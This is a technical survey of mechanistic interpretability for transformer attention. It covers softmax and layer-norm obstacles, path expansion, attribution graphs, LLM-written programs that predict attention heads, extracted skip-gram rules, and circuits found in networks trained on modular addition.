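Softmax makes each attention weight depend on the other tokens in the text. A formula that uses only the two tokens involved therefore cannot give the right weight, since the same pair had a weight of 0.665 in one text and 0.237 in the other. Only the ratio of two weights is independent of the rest of the text. The first token had 2.72 times the weight of the second in both texts.

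This competition lets a head implement "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score. If A scores 10 and B scores 5, A gets more than 99% of their combined weight when both are present. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes heads in GPT-2 whose output depends on which of two kinds of token is more frequent. In the simplest case, both kinds have the same score, but the first has a value of +1 and the second a value of −1. With n₁ tokens of the first kind and n₂ of the second, the output is (n₁ − n₂)/(n₁ + n₂). This formula is short, but its variables are counts over the whole text, so a search given only the vectors at two positions could not find it.

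Attention often selects content, which is easier to express in a program than in algebra. "Find the last place where this word occurred and copy the word after it" takes a line or two of code. An algebraic version needs a sum over positions, a shift by one place and a test of whether two words from a vocabulary of 50,000 match. The usual operators of symbolic regression include none of these. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) considered symbolic regression too difficult for attention even in a transformer whose heads can only point to single numbers, so they tested for simple patterns instead.

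The conditions for selection can also be irregular. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) examines a head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model splits the year 1776 into the tokens "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. When the researchers tried each year from 1000 to 1999 in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, although individual examples had suggested that it did so for the whole range. A program can include that limit as a condition, but a smooth formula needs a steep step at an arbitrary place.

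Layer normalisation adds another shared denominator, because it divides every entry of a vector by the same standard deviation. The vector (2, −2, 0, 0) has a standard deviation of 1.41, so its first entry becomes 1.41. If an earlier layer adds an unrelated feature that changes the vector to (2, −2, 4, −4), the standard deviation is 3.16 and the first entry becomes 0.63. A change in one feature therefore rescales all the others, which affects the attention weights. For example, halving a query halves the scores 2, 1 and 0, which reduces the first weight from 0.665 to 0.506.

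Many models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions, so the score depends on the distance between two tokens as well as on their vectors. This is a smaller obstacle, because the rotation has a known formula.

The same parts of the model are also difficult to handle in proofs. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses features from a sparse dictionary to work towards short proofs about a whole network, and reports that attention and layer normalisation still lack a complete treatment. Its early results on attention are encouraging. In one example, one pair of query and key features interacted much more strongly than any other.

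### Paths through many heads

A formula for each head would still leave the question of what the heads do together. Elhage and colleagues studied this in small transformers with attention heads but no feed-forward layers, and they ignored layer normalisation. If the attention weights are fixed, each head is a linear operation, and each layer adds its heads' outputs to the stream. For two layers with one head each, h₁ and h₂, the result is

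(1 + h₂)(1 + h₁)x = x + h₁x + h₂x + h₂h₁x

This is the path expansion, in which each term is one route from the input to the output. The first term skips both heads, the next two use one head each, and the last uses both, with h₂ moving information that h₁ has already moved. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the last term brings information from two tokens back.

With one layer, the expansion describes the model completely. Each head raises or lowers the probability of a next word based on the current word and one earlier word. After "keep", for example, a head might make "mind" more likely when the current word is "in", and "bay" more likely when it is "at". How strongly the head attends to "keep" depends on the current word, but the effect of "keep" on the next word does not, so the head must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues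 found many such errors by reading the weights, but the table of effects on the next word has about 2.5 billion entries for a single head. They compare their understanding of the model to knowing how to query a large database, because the algorithm is not mysterious but nobody can hold all of it in mind.

With more layers, the number of terms explodes. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads. A path can pass through any one of the 12 heads in a layer or skip the layer, which gives 13 choices per layer and

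13¹² ≈ 2.3 × 10¹³

paths, even without feed-forward layers. At a million paths a second, a computer would need about nine months to go through them.

Most of these paths may hardly matter. Only 144 of them use exactly one head, and 9,504 use two. When Elhage and colleagues removed the two-head paths from a two-layer model, its predictions became only slightly worse, though they expect such paths to matter more in larger models. There are too many paths to write out the whole expansion, but a short list of the important ones might still approximate it well.

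A more serious problem is that the expansion treats the attention weights as fixed, although earlier heads help determine them. For example, if a prompt mentions an Aunt Sally and its next sentence breaks off after the word "Aunt", a model should continue with "Sally". In the two-layer models, a head in the first layer attends to the previous token, so it can record at "Sally" that the previous word was "Aunt". A head in the second layer, called an induction head, compares the current word, "Aunt", with these records, attends to "Sally" and copies it. The first head affects the prediction by changing the second head's key at "Sally", and the expansion omits this effect.

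Researchers can expand the attention scores too, but each score is the product of a query and a key, so every path on the query side pairs with every path on the key side. In a model the size of GPT-2 Small, a head in the last layer has 13¹¹ possible paths on each side, which makes about 3 × 10²⁴ pairs. Even this count treats the attention weights of all the earlier heads as fixed.

### Circuit tracing with fixed attention

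Circuit tracing instead explains a model's computation on one prompt at a time. An attribution graph has a node for each active feature and an edge for each direct contribution of one feature to another. *Circuit Tracing* uses transcoders for the feed-forward layers and treats the attention weights and normalisation denominators from the chosen prompt as constants. The input to each feature is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

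Treating these quantities as constants removes two of the obstacles, the competition in softmax and the shared denominator, but leaves the quantities unexplained. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the graph has a strong edge from "Sally" to the prediction of "Sally". This edge shows that the model copied the word, but not why it attended to it. In another example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was given three options for the year World War II ended and correctly answered B. The graph traced the answer to the letter "B" in the list but did not show how the model had picked out 1945. *Circuit Tracing* describes its graphs as "essentially useless" in many such cases.

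Even after pruning, the graphs are large, often with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Matching the original model exactly on a prompt also does not guarantee that the replacement model uses the same mechanism. When researchers changed a feature in both models, the effects one layer later were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

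### Explaining where a head attends

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an explanation of the scores. They write the vectors at both positions as sums of dictionary features and multiply out the dot product:

score = Σ (strength of query feature a) · (strength of key feature b) · wₐᵦ + remaining terms

The sum runs over all pairs of features, and each constant wₐᵦ follows from the features' directions and the head's matrices. The remaining terms come from biases and from whatever the dictionary does not reproduce. If 100 features are active at each position, a single score includes 10,000 products, but the largest few are often informative.

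In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads combined a general preference for names with a more specific match between features for the names of aunts and uncles. Removing the aunt-and-uncle feature from the keys of these heads made the model predict common names for aunts instead of "Sally". In the multiple-choice example, a "correct answer" feature at the right option attracted attention, and moving this feature to another option changed the model's answer. Errors in the dictionary obscured the earlier steps, so the researchers could not trace how the model had determined which answer was correct.

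The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism in how the model answers whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour fitted, and others did so when it didn't. The model did not seem to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated one. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no.

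Kamath and colleagues also found that the number of possible paths through attention heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. They therefore describe the residual stream with a new dictionary at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. However, this makes effects through the feed-forward layers nonlinear, and the explanation may hold only for the prompt being studied.

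Their method explains scores, not weights. A head may attend to a word because the alternatives scored badly, which someone can notice only by inspecting the alternatives by hand. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) explain the softmax weight itself in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They split a head's input into contributions from earlier components along particular directions. They then remove the most important contributions one by one until the weight falls below a threshold, and take the removed contributions as the explanation.

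Franco and colleagues tested this on unfinished sentences. For example, Mary and John visit a shop, John hands a bottle to someone, and the model should continue with "Mary". In Gemma-2 2B, an earlier version of the method produced circuits averaging 688 components and 7,086 connections. The new version reduced this to 87 components and 215 connections, partly by using the true softmax weight and partly by defining the contributions more precisely.

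They then had a language model describe each contribution. By their test, 63% of the contributions were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test is lenient, since a description passes if it fits the strongest examples significantly more often than random ones. The method also stops at the feed-forward layers, so it does not explain why they produced a contribution.

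In GPT-2 Small, the same attention head copied the right name whichever name came first, but the information it received depended on the order. When the right name came second, earlier heads marked it as the second item in a pair. When it came first, the copying head relied on more general cues. A formula fitted to sentences with one order would therefore have described only one of the mechanisms that guide this head.

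Luger and colleagues looked at attention heads across ordinary text instead of selected prompts and found that a head's overall behaviour rarely matched its role in a narrow task. The head that links the two parts of a year also links the parts of long words and attends from one line break to an earlier one. Three separate descriptions might cover most of what it does. The head that selects multiple-choice answers seems to have one general function, finding content marked as relevant, but it uses many features to do so. A faithful description may need many directions at once, and researchers have little experience interpreting them together.

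A third head followed a rule clearly in a controlled test but much less clearly in ordinary text. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the others. In one ordinary passage, about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a", so no rule about the visible words could have explained the connection.

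One response is to replace the heads with simpler units. Neuronpedia's online tool *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides graphs of Qwen3-1.7B that replace the original heads with sparse attention units developed at Fudan University and use transcoders for the feed-forward layers. Each unit writes in a single direction, which makes its output easier to interpret. But according to Luger and colleagues, the unit's attention scores can still depend on many directions, so where it attends remains hard to describe.

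Another response is to retrain the model so that its heads attend to fewer positions. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this with GPT-2. Accounting for 90% of the contributions in an attribution graph took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the retrained model than in the original. However, the smaller graphs describe the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

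### Linear for one prompt

There is a case for thinking that attention is simpler than all this suggests. For any given input, a transformer is exactly linear once its gates are fixed, apart from constant bias terms. The gates are the attention weights, the normalisation denominators and the numbers SiLU(Vx) in each feed-forward layer. With these held constant, every remaining step is a weighted sum, and all the steps combine into one matrix M:

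output = M · input

This equation gives the model's next-token scores exactly and requires no search to find. It lets a researcher split each score into input-token contributions that sum to that score. Path expansion and attribution graphs would not work without it.

But M is different for every input. The function x² has the same property, because it equals x · x, where the first factor changes with the input. Fixing that factor at 3 gives 3x, which is correct at x = 3 but gives 12 instead of 16 at x = 4. Even at x = 3, the slope of 3x is 3, while the slope of x² is 6, because fixing one factor leaves out half the effect of changing x. In the same way, fixing the attention weights leaves out any effect that a word has by drawing attention to itself or away from other words. For a product xy, the result also depends on which factor is fixed, since fixing x attributes the whole effect to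 y and fixing y attributes it to x.

M is also long. For a 100-token prompt at Qwen's width, the map from the input vectors to the final vector has about 236 million coefficients. A formula that holds for other prompts would need to include formulas for the gates, which brings back every obstacle above.

### Heads that behave simply

The other argument for simplicity is that many heads do the same thing on almost every text. A head that always attends to the previous token has a weight of 1 there and 0 elsewhere, so its whole computation is

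outputᵢ = W_O W_V xᵢ₋₁

Softmax is no obstacle when a head's attention weights don't depend on the content. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, found that programs attending mostly to the first token approximate a substantial fraction of the heads in GPT-2. In these heads, a fixed pattern can replace the queries, keys and scores.

How much this helps depends on what the simple heads contribute. Heads often attend to the first token when they find no match, and Elhage and colleagues note that the values there tend to be small, so the head adds little to the stream. A good description of its weights then explains little of the model's behaviour. A formula for the previous-token head is more useful, since induction relies on that head. But a reader would discover that role only by studying the later heads that use its output, not from the formula itself.

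## Describing attention heads with programs and rules

Attention is often easier to express in code than in algebra, so Hayes and colleagues had a language model write Python programs that predict a head's attention weights. The programs take text as input, which avoids the long, unlabeled vectors that make searching for formulas so hard. Friedman and colleagues also wanted readable descriptions, but they extracted short rules from the weights of the heads.

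### Writing a program for each head

Hayes and colleagues published their method in June 2026. It has four steps:

1. They run a model on simple children's stories and record each head's attention matrix, which has one row per token. The row lists the weights that the token gives to all the tokens in the text.
2. They keep the largest 2.5% of the weights and list the token pairs in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens.
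3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reads the prompt and writes a Python function that turns any text into a predicted attention matrix. The function can use standard libraries for arithmetic and grammar.
4. They test the function, show Claude the texts on which it did best and worst, and ask for one revision. They keep whichever version fits better on other texts.

This produced 1,664 programs, one for every head in BERT, GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B. They cost about $150 in total, or nine cents each.

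*ViewLLM*, an earlier project page by Hayes, Andreas and Li, gives examples of such programs. One puts all of a token's attention weight on the next token, which is possible in BERT because it reads in both directions. Another spreads the weight over later punctuation marks. A third runs a grammar parser and connects each word to the words that depend on it. Anyone who knows Python can check these programs, and the third has a bug. It uses a word's place in the sentence as its token position, so if the model splits a word into three tokens, every later connection lands two positions too early. The parser is also a trained model, so a program of a dozen lines can still depend on a neural network.

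### Measuring the overlap

To measure how well a program fits, Hayes and colleagues compare the real matrix A with the predicted matrix B, entry by entry:

overlap = Σ min(A, B) / Σ max(A, B)

The overlap is 1 if the matrices are identical and 0 if they never put weight in the same place. Suppose a head has these weights on a text of three tokens, and the program always gives all the weight to the first token:

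| | Real weights | Predicted weights | Sum of minimums | Sum of maximums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Token 2 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Token 3 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The overlap is 2.4/3.6, or 67%. The program put 2.4 of the 3 units of attention in the right place, a share of s = 0.8. Because every row sums to 1, the overlap is always s/(2 − s).

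The next table gives the average overlap for the best program in each model's library. The last column converts that average into a share of attention.

| Model | Programs in the library | Average overlap | Equivalent share in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 69% | 82% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 74% | 85% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 79% | 88% |

BERT did much worse, and most of its heads had no good match. Even in the other models, a substantial fraction of heads had an overlap below 40%. The averages also fit poorly with the appendix, which describes Llama's scores as generally moderate and contrasts them with high-confidence matches in GPT-2.

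The program that best fitted a head was often one Claude had written for a different head. Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that some programs are general enough to describe several heads, but near-duplicate programs would have the same effect. If 40 heads all attend to the first token and have almost identical programs, each head's own program has only about a 1 in 40 chance of fitting it best. Either way, a good score is weak evidence that Claude understood the particular head it was shown.

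Many heads attend mostly to the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) measured this pattern in layers 4 to 11 of GPT-2 Small. In 40-token texts, tokens in the second half gave the first token an average of 56% of their attention. A program that always chooses the first token would therefore place at least 56% of the attention correctly in those layers, for an average overlap of about 39% or more. The comparison with the 69% figure is rough because the texts and layers differ, but a one-line program would reach a good part of it.

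Sinks may also explain why overlap rises with model size. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of heads with a strong sink rises from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 73% and 78% in the two larger versions. Hayes and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that heads in larger models have narrower functions, which are easier to describe. The overlap comparison also used four to five times as many candidate programs for the two Llama models as for GPT-2, which makes a good match more likely.

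### Putting the programs into the model

A program can closely match a head's attention weights and still miss what the rest of the model uses. Hayes and colleagues therefore replaced the real weights with the programs' predictions while the model was running, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap. In the best case, replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by only 16%. They measured this on the same collection of children's stories they had used to write the programs, so the increase could be larger on other text.

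Replacing up to 30–40% of the heads did not significantly reduce scores on six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method "can almost completely capture the functional role" of that many heads.

That conclusion is too strong, partly because a program replaces only the query and key matrices. These hold half of a head's weights, which total about 197,000 in GPT-2 Small. The program doesn't describe the value and output matrices, which determine what the head copies.

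The order of replacement is another problem. Heads that nearly always attend to the first token are easy to predict, so many of them are among the first to go. If such a program gives all the weight to the first token, the head's output at every position is

output = W_O W_V x₁

The program makes the head output the same vector at every position in the text. Since the first token's value vector tends to be small, replacing the head with the program is often almost the same as deleting the head.

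A program can also have a high overlap with a head and still miss the cases where the head has an effect. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token. In their example, the apostrophe has the largest value vector and the first token has the smallest, so the head does almost nothing unless the previous token is an apostrophe. If one token in 50 follows an apostrophe, a program that always chooses the first token would be wrong in all of those cases and still have an overlap of 96%.

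### Comparing programs with deletion and with wrong patterns

If deleting an attention head does no more damage than replacing it with a program, the program has not explained anything the model's performance depends on. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested deletion in 14 models. For each input, they set the outputs of selected heads to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In Llama-3.2-3B, they could remove 8.3% of heads, chosen for attending to the first token, while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

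This would mean that deletion accounts for roughly a quarter of the 30–40% of heads that programs could replace. The true share could be quite different, because the exams differ and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose new heads for each input. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that some models' scores improved after the first few replacements, and that this may resemble the effect of pruning.

Attention weights are also a poor guide to which heads are expendable. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose heads by their attention to the first token, they could remove only 4.6% of heads, averaged over the 14 models. They could remove 12.2% by using the best of their other measures for each model, usually the size of the head's output. A head can attend mostly to the first token and still have an important effect through its remaining attention, especially if the other tokens' value vectors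 are large.

Giving heads the wrong attention pattern tests whether the choice of program matters. When Hayes and colleagues used a simple positional pattern instead of the programs in TinyLlama, replacing only 5% of the heads raised perplexity by more than 1,000%. The programs did far better, so they contain information about where the heads attend. But this baseline is easier to beat than deleting the heads, because a deleted head adds nothing to the residual stream, while a head with the wrong pattern copies information from places it would normally ignore.

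Across all pairs of heads and programs, higher overlap correlated with a smaller rise in perplexity, with a rank correlation above 0.9 in magnitude for every model. Part of this correlation could come from heads that are both easy to predict and unimportant. Comparing each program with deleting the same head would separate the two effects.

Even a program that passes these tests describes only a head's behaviour, not the mechanism that produces it. In GPT-2, Ran-Milo and colleagues traced the sink to the first token's position rather than its identity. Blanking the token's vector left the sink almost unchanged, while giving the first position the second position's positional vector cut the average attention weight on the first token from 56% to 2%. The sink also depends on a constant that GPT-2 adds to each query. Many other models develop sinks without such a constant, so the same one-line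 program would fit heads that work differently.

### Rules for what a head writes

Friedman and colleagues (October 2025) tried to describe what a head writes as well as where it attends. They trained a sparse dictionary of 2,048 features on the output of each head in GPT-2 Small, then looked for rules that predict when each feature becomes active. They distinguish three kinds of rule:

- A skip-gram rule activates a feature when one thing appears anywhere before another. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" could promote "English".
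- An absence rule prevents this in certain cases. If the city is Montreal, "English" becomes less likely.
- A counting rule depends on how often something appears, or on which of two things appears more often.

The rules come from two scores that the researchers calculate from the head's weights and the dictionaries. The attention score measures how strongly a feature at the current token makes the head attend to a feature at an earlier token. The value score measures how much the earlier feature promotes the output feature. A pair of features that scores high on both forms a skip-gram rule. In one first-layer head, the top pair for one output feature was "If" and "then", with a value score of 0.139 and an attention score of 0.132. The texts that activated this output feature contained sentences of the form "If …, then".

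The dictionary for the head's input has 24,576 features, so there are about 604 million possible pairs. Friedman and colleagues first take the 100 earlier features with the highest value scores. For each of these, they take the 100 current features with the highest attention scores, which leaves 10,000 pairs. They then rank the pairs either by the product of the two scores or by how sensitive the output feature is to each pair on a small set of texts. The final description is a list of pairs, and it predicts that the output feature is active if any of them matches.

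In one test, about 100 skip-gram rules described most features well. Ranking by sensitivity found more of the active cases with fewer rules, but it also produced more false alarms. The test was fairly easy, because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with random texts that didn't activate it at all. Few random texts contain "If" followed by "then", so a cruder rule that matched only "then" might have scored nearly as well. The test also didn't measure how active a feature was.

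### Where the rules fail

Absence rules are common. Friedman and colleagues give their share of first-layer features as over a quarter in one passage and over a third in another, and their share across all layers as a majority. One feature activates on "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, unless the address contains "twitter". "Twitter" attracts more attention than "://" (0.097 against 0.079) but has a value score of about zero, so it suppresses the feature mainly by taking attention away from "://".

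Someone who looked only at texts that activate this feature would see web addresses and could easily miss the exception. Such exceptions matter in ordinary text, since 5–25% of the examples that match a skip-gram rule also contain something that interferes with it. To check that the interference was real, the researchers added one to four copies of an interfering word to the start of texts. The feature became less active with each added copy.

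They found only a few counting rules. In one, a first-layer feature is more active when "games" appears several times. A list of pairs can't express this rule because it only shows whether a match exists.

The method also assumes that the feature that attracts attention is the one that determines the output. This assumption fails for a head that attends to the previous token because of its position and then responds to whether that token is an adjective. Rules also apply directly to words only in the first layer. In later layers, they refer to features that need rules of their own, so a description in terms of words gets longer with every layer.

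Friedman and colleagues found that later layers were harder to describe, while Hayes and colleagues found that earlier layers were generally harder. Both results can be right because overlap counts every position, including the many where a head just attends to the first token, while the test of the rules concentrates on positions where a feature is most active.

The rules are more specific than the programs, but there are far more of them. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, each with 2,048 output features. If each feature needed 100 rules, the full description would have about 29 million rules, compared with one program per head. The model itself has only about 124 million parameters.

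## Small transformers that have been translated

A full translation of GPT-2 would take millions of rules, but some much smaller transformers, each trained on a single task, have translations that fit on a page. Researchers worked out the first translations by hand. Later methods extract programs automatically, usually from networks designed for that purpose.

### A formula for modular addition

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 is 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to add modulo 113. The model reads two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign, and scores each of the 113 possible answers c. It has about 227,000 weights and a single block, with four attention heads, a feed-forward layer of 512 neurons and no layer normalisation.

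The researchers found that the scores closely follow a short formula:

score(c) = Σ αₖ · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

Each αₖ is a fitted constant. For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so all five cosines equal 1. For a wrong answer, they differ and partly cancel. A single cosine would barely distinguish some wrong answers from the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. The other four cosines for this answer are −0.990, 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418, so with equal weights the five add up to 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

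The network gets there by placing each number on circles, with one circle per frequency k. Writing w for 2πk/113, the number a has the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). The attention heads and the feed-forward layer combine the two numbers according to a standard identity,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. The final matrices then compare the result with cos(wc) and sin(wc) for each possible answer.

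Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies with a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence of numbers into waves. A program like PySR would probably have struggled to find them, although the formula has only three variables. Over the full set of inputs, cosines with different whole-number values of k are uncorrelated. A formula with k = 13 in place of 14 therefore fits no better than a constant, which gives the search little guidance toward the right value.

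The researchers tested the formula in several ways:

- With fitted constants, it explained 95% of the variation in the scores. Using it in place of the real scores cut the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.
- Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%.
- They replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with quadratic polynomials in sines and cosines, using one frequency per neuron. The loss rose by only 3%.
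- The formula implies that only ten directions in the feed-forward layer's activity matter, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Deleting those ten raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 for blind guessing.

The formula adds more accurately than the network, so it isn't a perfect copy. But the tests cover the network's internals as well as its outputs, which isn't true for most surrogates.

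This was possible because the task has only 12,769 input pairs, so the researchers could examine every one, and because trigonometry suits it perfectly. Training also mattered. The network first memorised its examples, which were 30% of all pairs, and began to get the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Grokking never happened without a penalty on large weights or a similar restriction.

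### Clocks, pizzas and rectangles

The identity above requires multiplication. An attention head can multiply because its attention weights and its values both depend on the input. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, prevented this by fixing the attention weights, which left ReLUs as the only nonlinear functions. The network still learned to add, this time modulo 59, but by a different method. They call the original method the clock and the new one the pizza.

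The pizza method takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 2 and 4 and the midpoint between 1 and 5 both lie towards 3. The midpoint between 7 and 11 lies towards 9, on the opposite side. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on. This requires absolute values, and two ReLUs can compute each one.

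The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 have different sums, but both midpoints are at the centre. The formulas for the scores show the same weakness, where w is now 2πk/59:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the network to one circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula 75%. The network got 32.8% of pairs right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another. Small changes in a network's size or attention could switch it from one method to the other. Some networks used several imperfect versions of the pizza method at once, and others used neither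 method.

This left open how the ReLU neurons find the right line. The midpoint's angle is w(a + b)/2 and the output needs w(a + b), so the feed-forward layer has to double the angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, noticed that each neuron responds mainly to one frequency with some phase φ, and that its output weights follow a wave whose phase is 2φ. Adding up many such neurons approximates an integral:

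∫ ReLU( cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ) ) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here φ runs once around the circle, from −π to π. The integral is the area under a curve, and each neuron contributes one rectangle to an approximation of that area. The rectangle's height is the value of the curve at the neuron's phase, and its width comes from the size of the neuron's weights. Because the phases are spread fairly evenly, the rectangles' total area is close to the integral.

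In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum differed from the integral by 3–5% on average, depending on the frequency. They also proved upper bounds on the error without running the layer on every input. These were much looser, at 48–70%, because the proof assumes that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere and ignores errors that cancel. The bounds still hold for every input, a guarantee that is rare for a surrogate of a feed-forward layer.

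Of 151 networks trained from different random starts, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. In those 100, the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

In the network they studied most closely, the clock formula fit the scores as a whole better than the pizza formula did (98% of the variation against 86%), even though the attention weights are fixed. Someone who saw only the scores would therefore have chosen the wrong algorithm. Yip and colleagues traced the clock formula's better fit to a weak second frequency in most neurons, at double the main one. This second frequency raises the right answer's score when the midpoint is too close to the centre. Zhong and colleagues had also noticed doubled frequencies but thought they contributed little to the predictions.

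### Disputes over the algorithm

Nobody disputes that the circles exist, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies of modular addition that found them. Researchers disagree about whether the clock and the pizza are really two algorithms. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) treats them as two routes to the same result, since both turn a pair of angles into a single angle, though through different intermediate steps.

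McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that MLPs and transformers of one to four layers all follow one scheme, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and 13 identify any number from 0 to 90. If they are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. In a network, each frequency likewise narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the right answer belongs to every group. A prime modulus has no exact groups of this kind, so the candidates are only approximately equivalent. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed to separate the right answer clearly from the rest grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and their trained networks followed this pattern.

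Their scheme covers more networks than either older account but describes each one in less detail. For example, it leaves out the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which determines the pairs (a, b) that a pizza network is most likely to get wrong. The scheme is therefore better for predicting what networks in general will learn, while the older accounts are better for predicting what a particular network will do.

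A sharper dispute arose over networks that combine permutations, which are reorderings of a few objects. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the account of Nanda and colleagues by proposing that these networks multiply matrices that represent permutations, instead of using sines and cosines. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) used the same experimental setup and found no such multiplication. In its account, the network scores each candidate answer by counting how many of certain sets of permutations, called cosets, contain both that candidate and the correct answer. These counts correlate with the scores that matrix multiplication would give, so a good fit to the scores cannot show which account is right.

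Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proposed a stricter test of an explanation, which is whether it helps someone prove how accurate the network is in less time than it takes to try every input. They combined the two earlier explanations using structure that both had missed. For permutations of five objects, which make 14,400 input pairs, proofs based on the combined explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, three times faster than trying every pair. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. For the other 55% of networks, either the explanation is incomplete or the proof is too loose, even though these are one-layer networks on a task that mathematicians understand completely.

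### Programs from recurrent networks

All this took specialists a great deal of work. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole process with a program called MIPS, but for recurrent networks instead of transformers. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a vector called the hidden state:

new state = f(old state, input)

output = g(new state)

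Both f and g are small MLPs. MIPS then takes four steps:

1. It trains networks of different sizes and looks for the smallest that gets every test example right.
2. It changes the coordinates of the hidden state in ways that leave the outputs the same but make the weights simpler, and rounds weights that are nearly whole numbers.
3. It groups the hidden states into clusters and labels each cluster with bits or whole numbers. The network is now a finite-state machine, which has a limited set of states and a table that gives the next state for every state and input.
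4. It searches for the shortest Boolean or integer formula that reproduces the table.

For a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, enough for two bits. They turned out to be the digit to write down and the carry. With s and t as the current digits of the two numbers, MIPS extracted

digit = carry XOR s XOR t

new carry = 1 if carry + s + t > 1, otherwise 0

where XOR gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is the method taught in school. To add 11 and 11 (3 + 3), start from the right. The first column gives 0 and carries 1, the second gives 1 and carries 1, and the result is 110, or 6. Michaud and colleagues also proved with a verification tool that this program adds binary numbers of any length correctly. The proof doesn't extend to the network, which might still fail on sequences much longer than those in the test.

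Whole numbers need a different kind of labelling. If the hidden states lie at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so MIPS can write the states as 0.2 + 1.5n and use n = 1, 2, 4 and 5 as labels.

The change of coordinates in step 2 is needed because the network's internal variables can come out as arbitrary mixtures, as they did in the particle networks and the Lorenz system. Without this step, MIPS translated a network that adds up the last five numbers into a program full of constants such as 190, 472 and 480. With it, the program stores the last five numbers and returns a + b + c + d + e.

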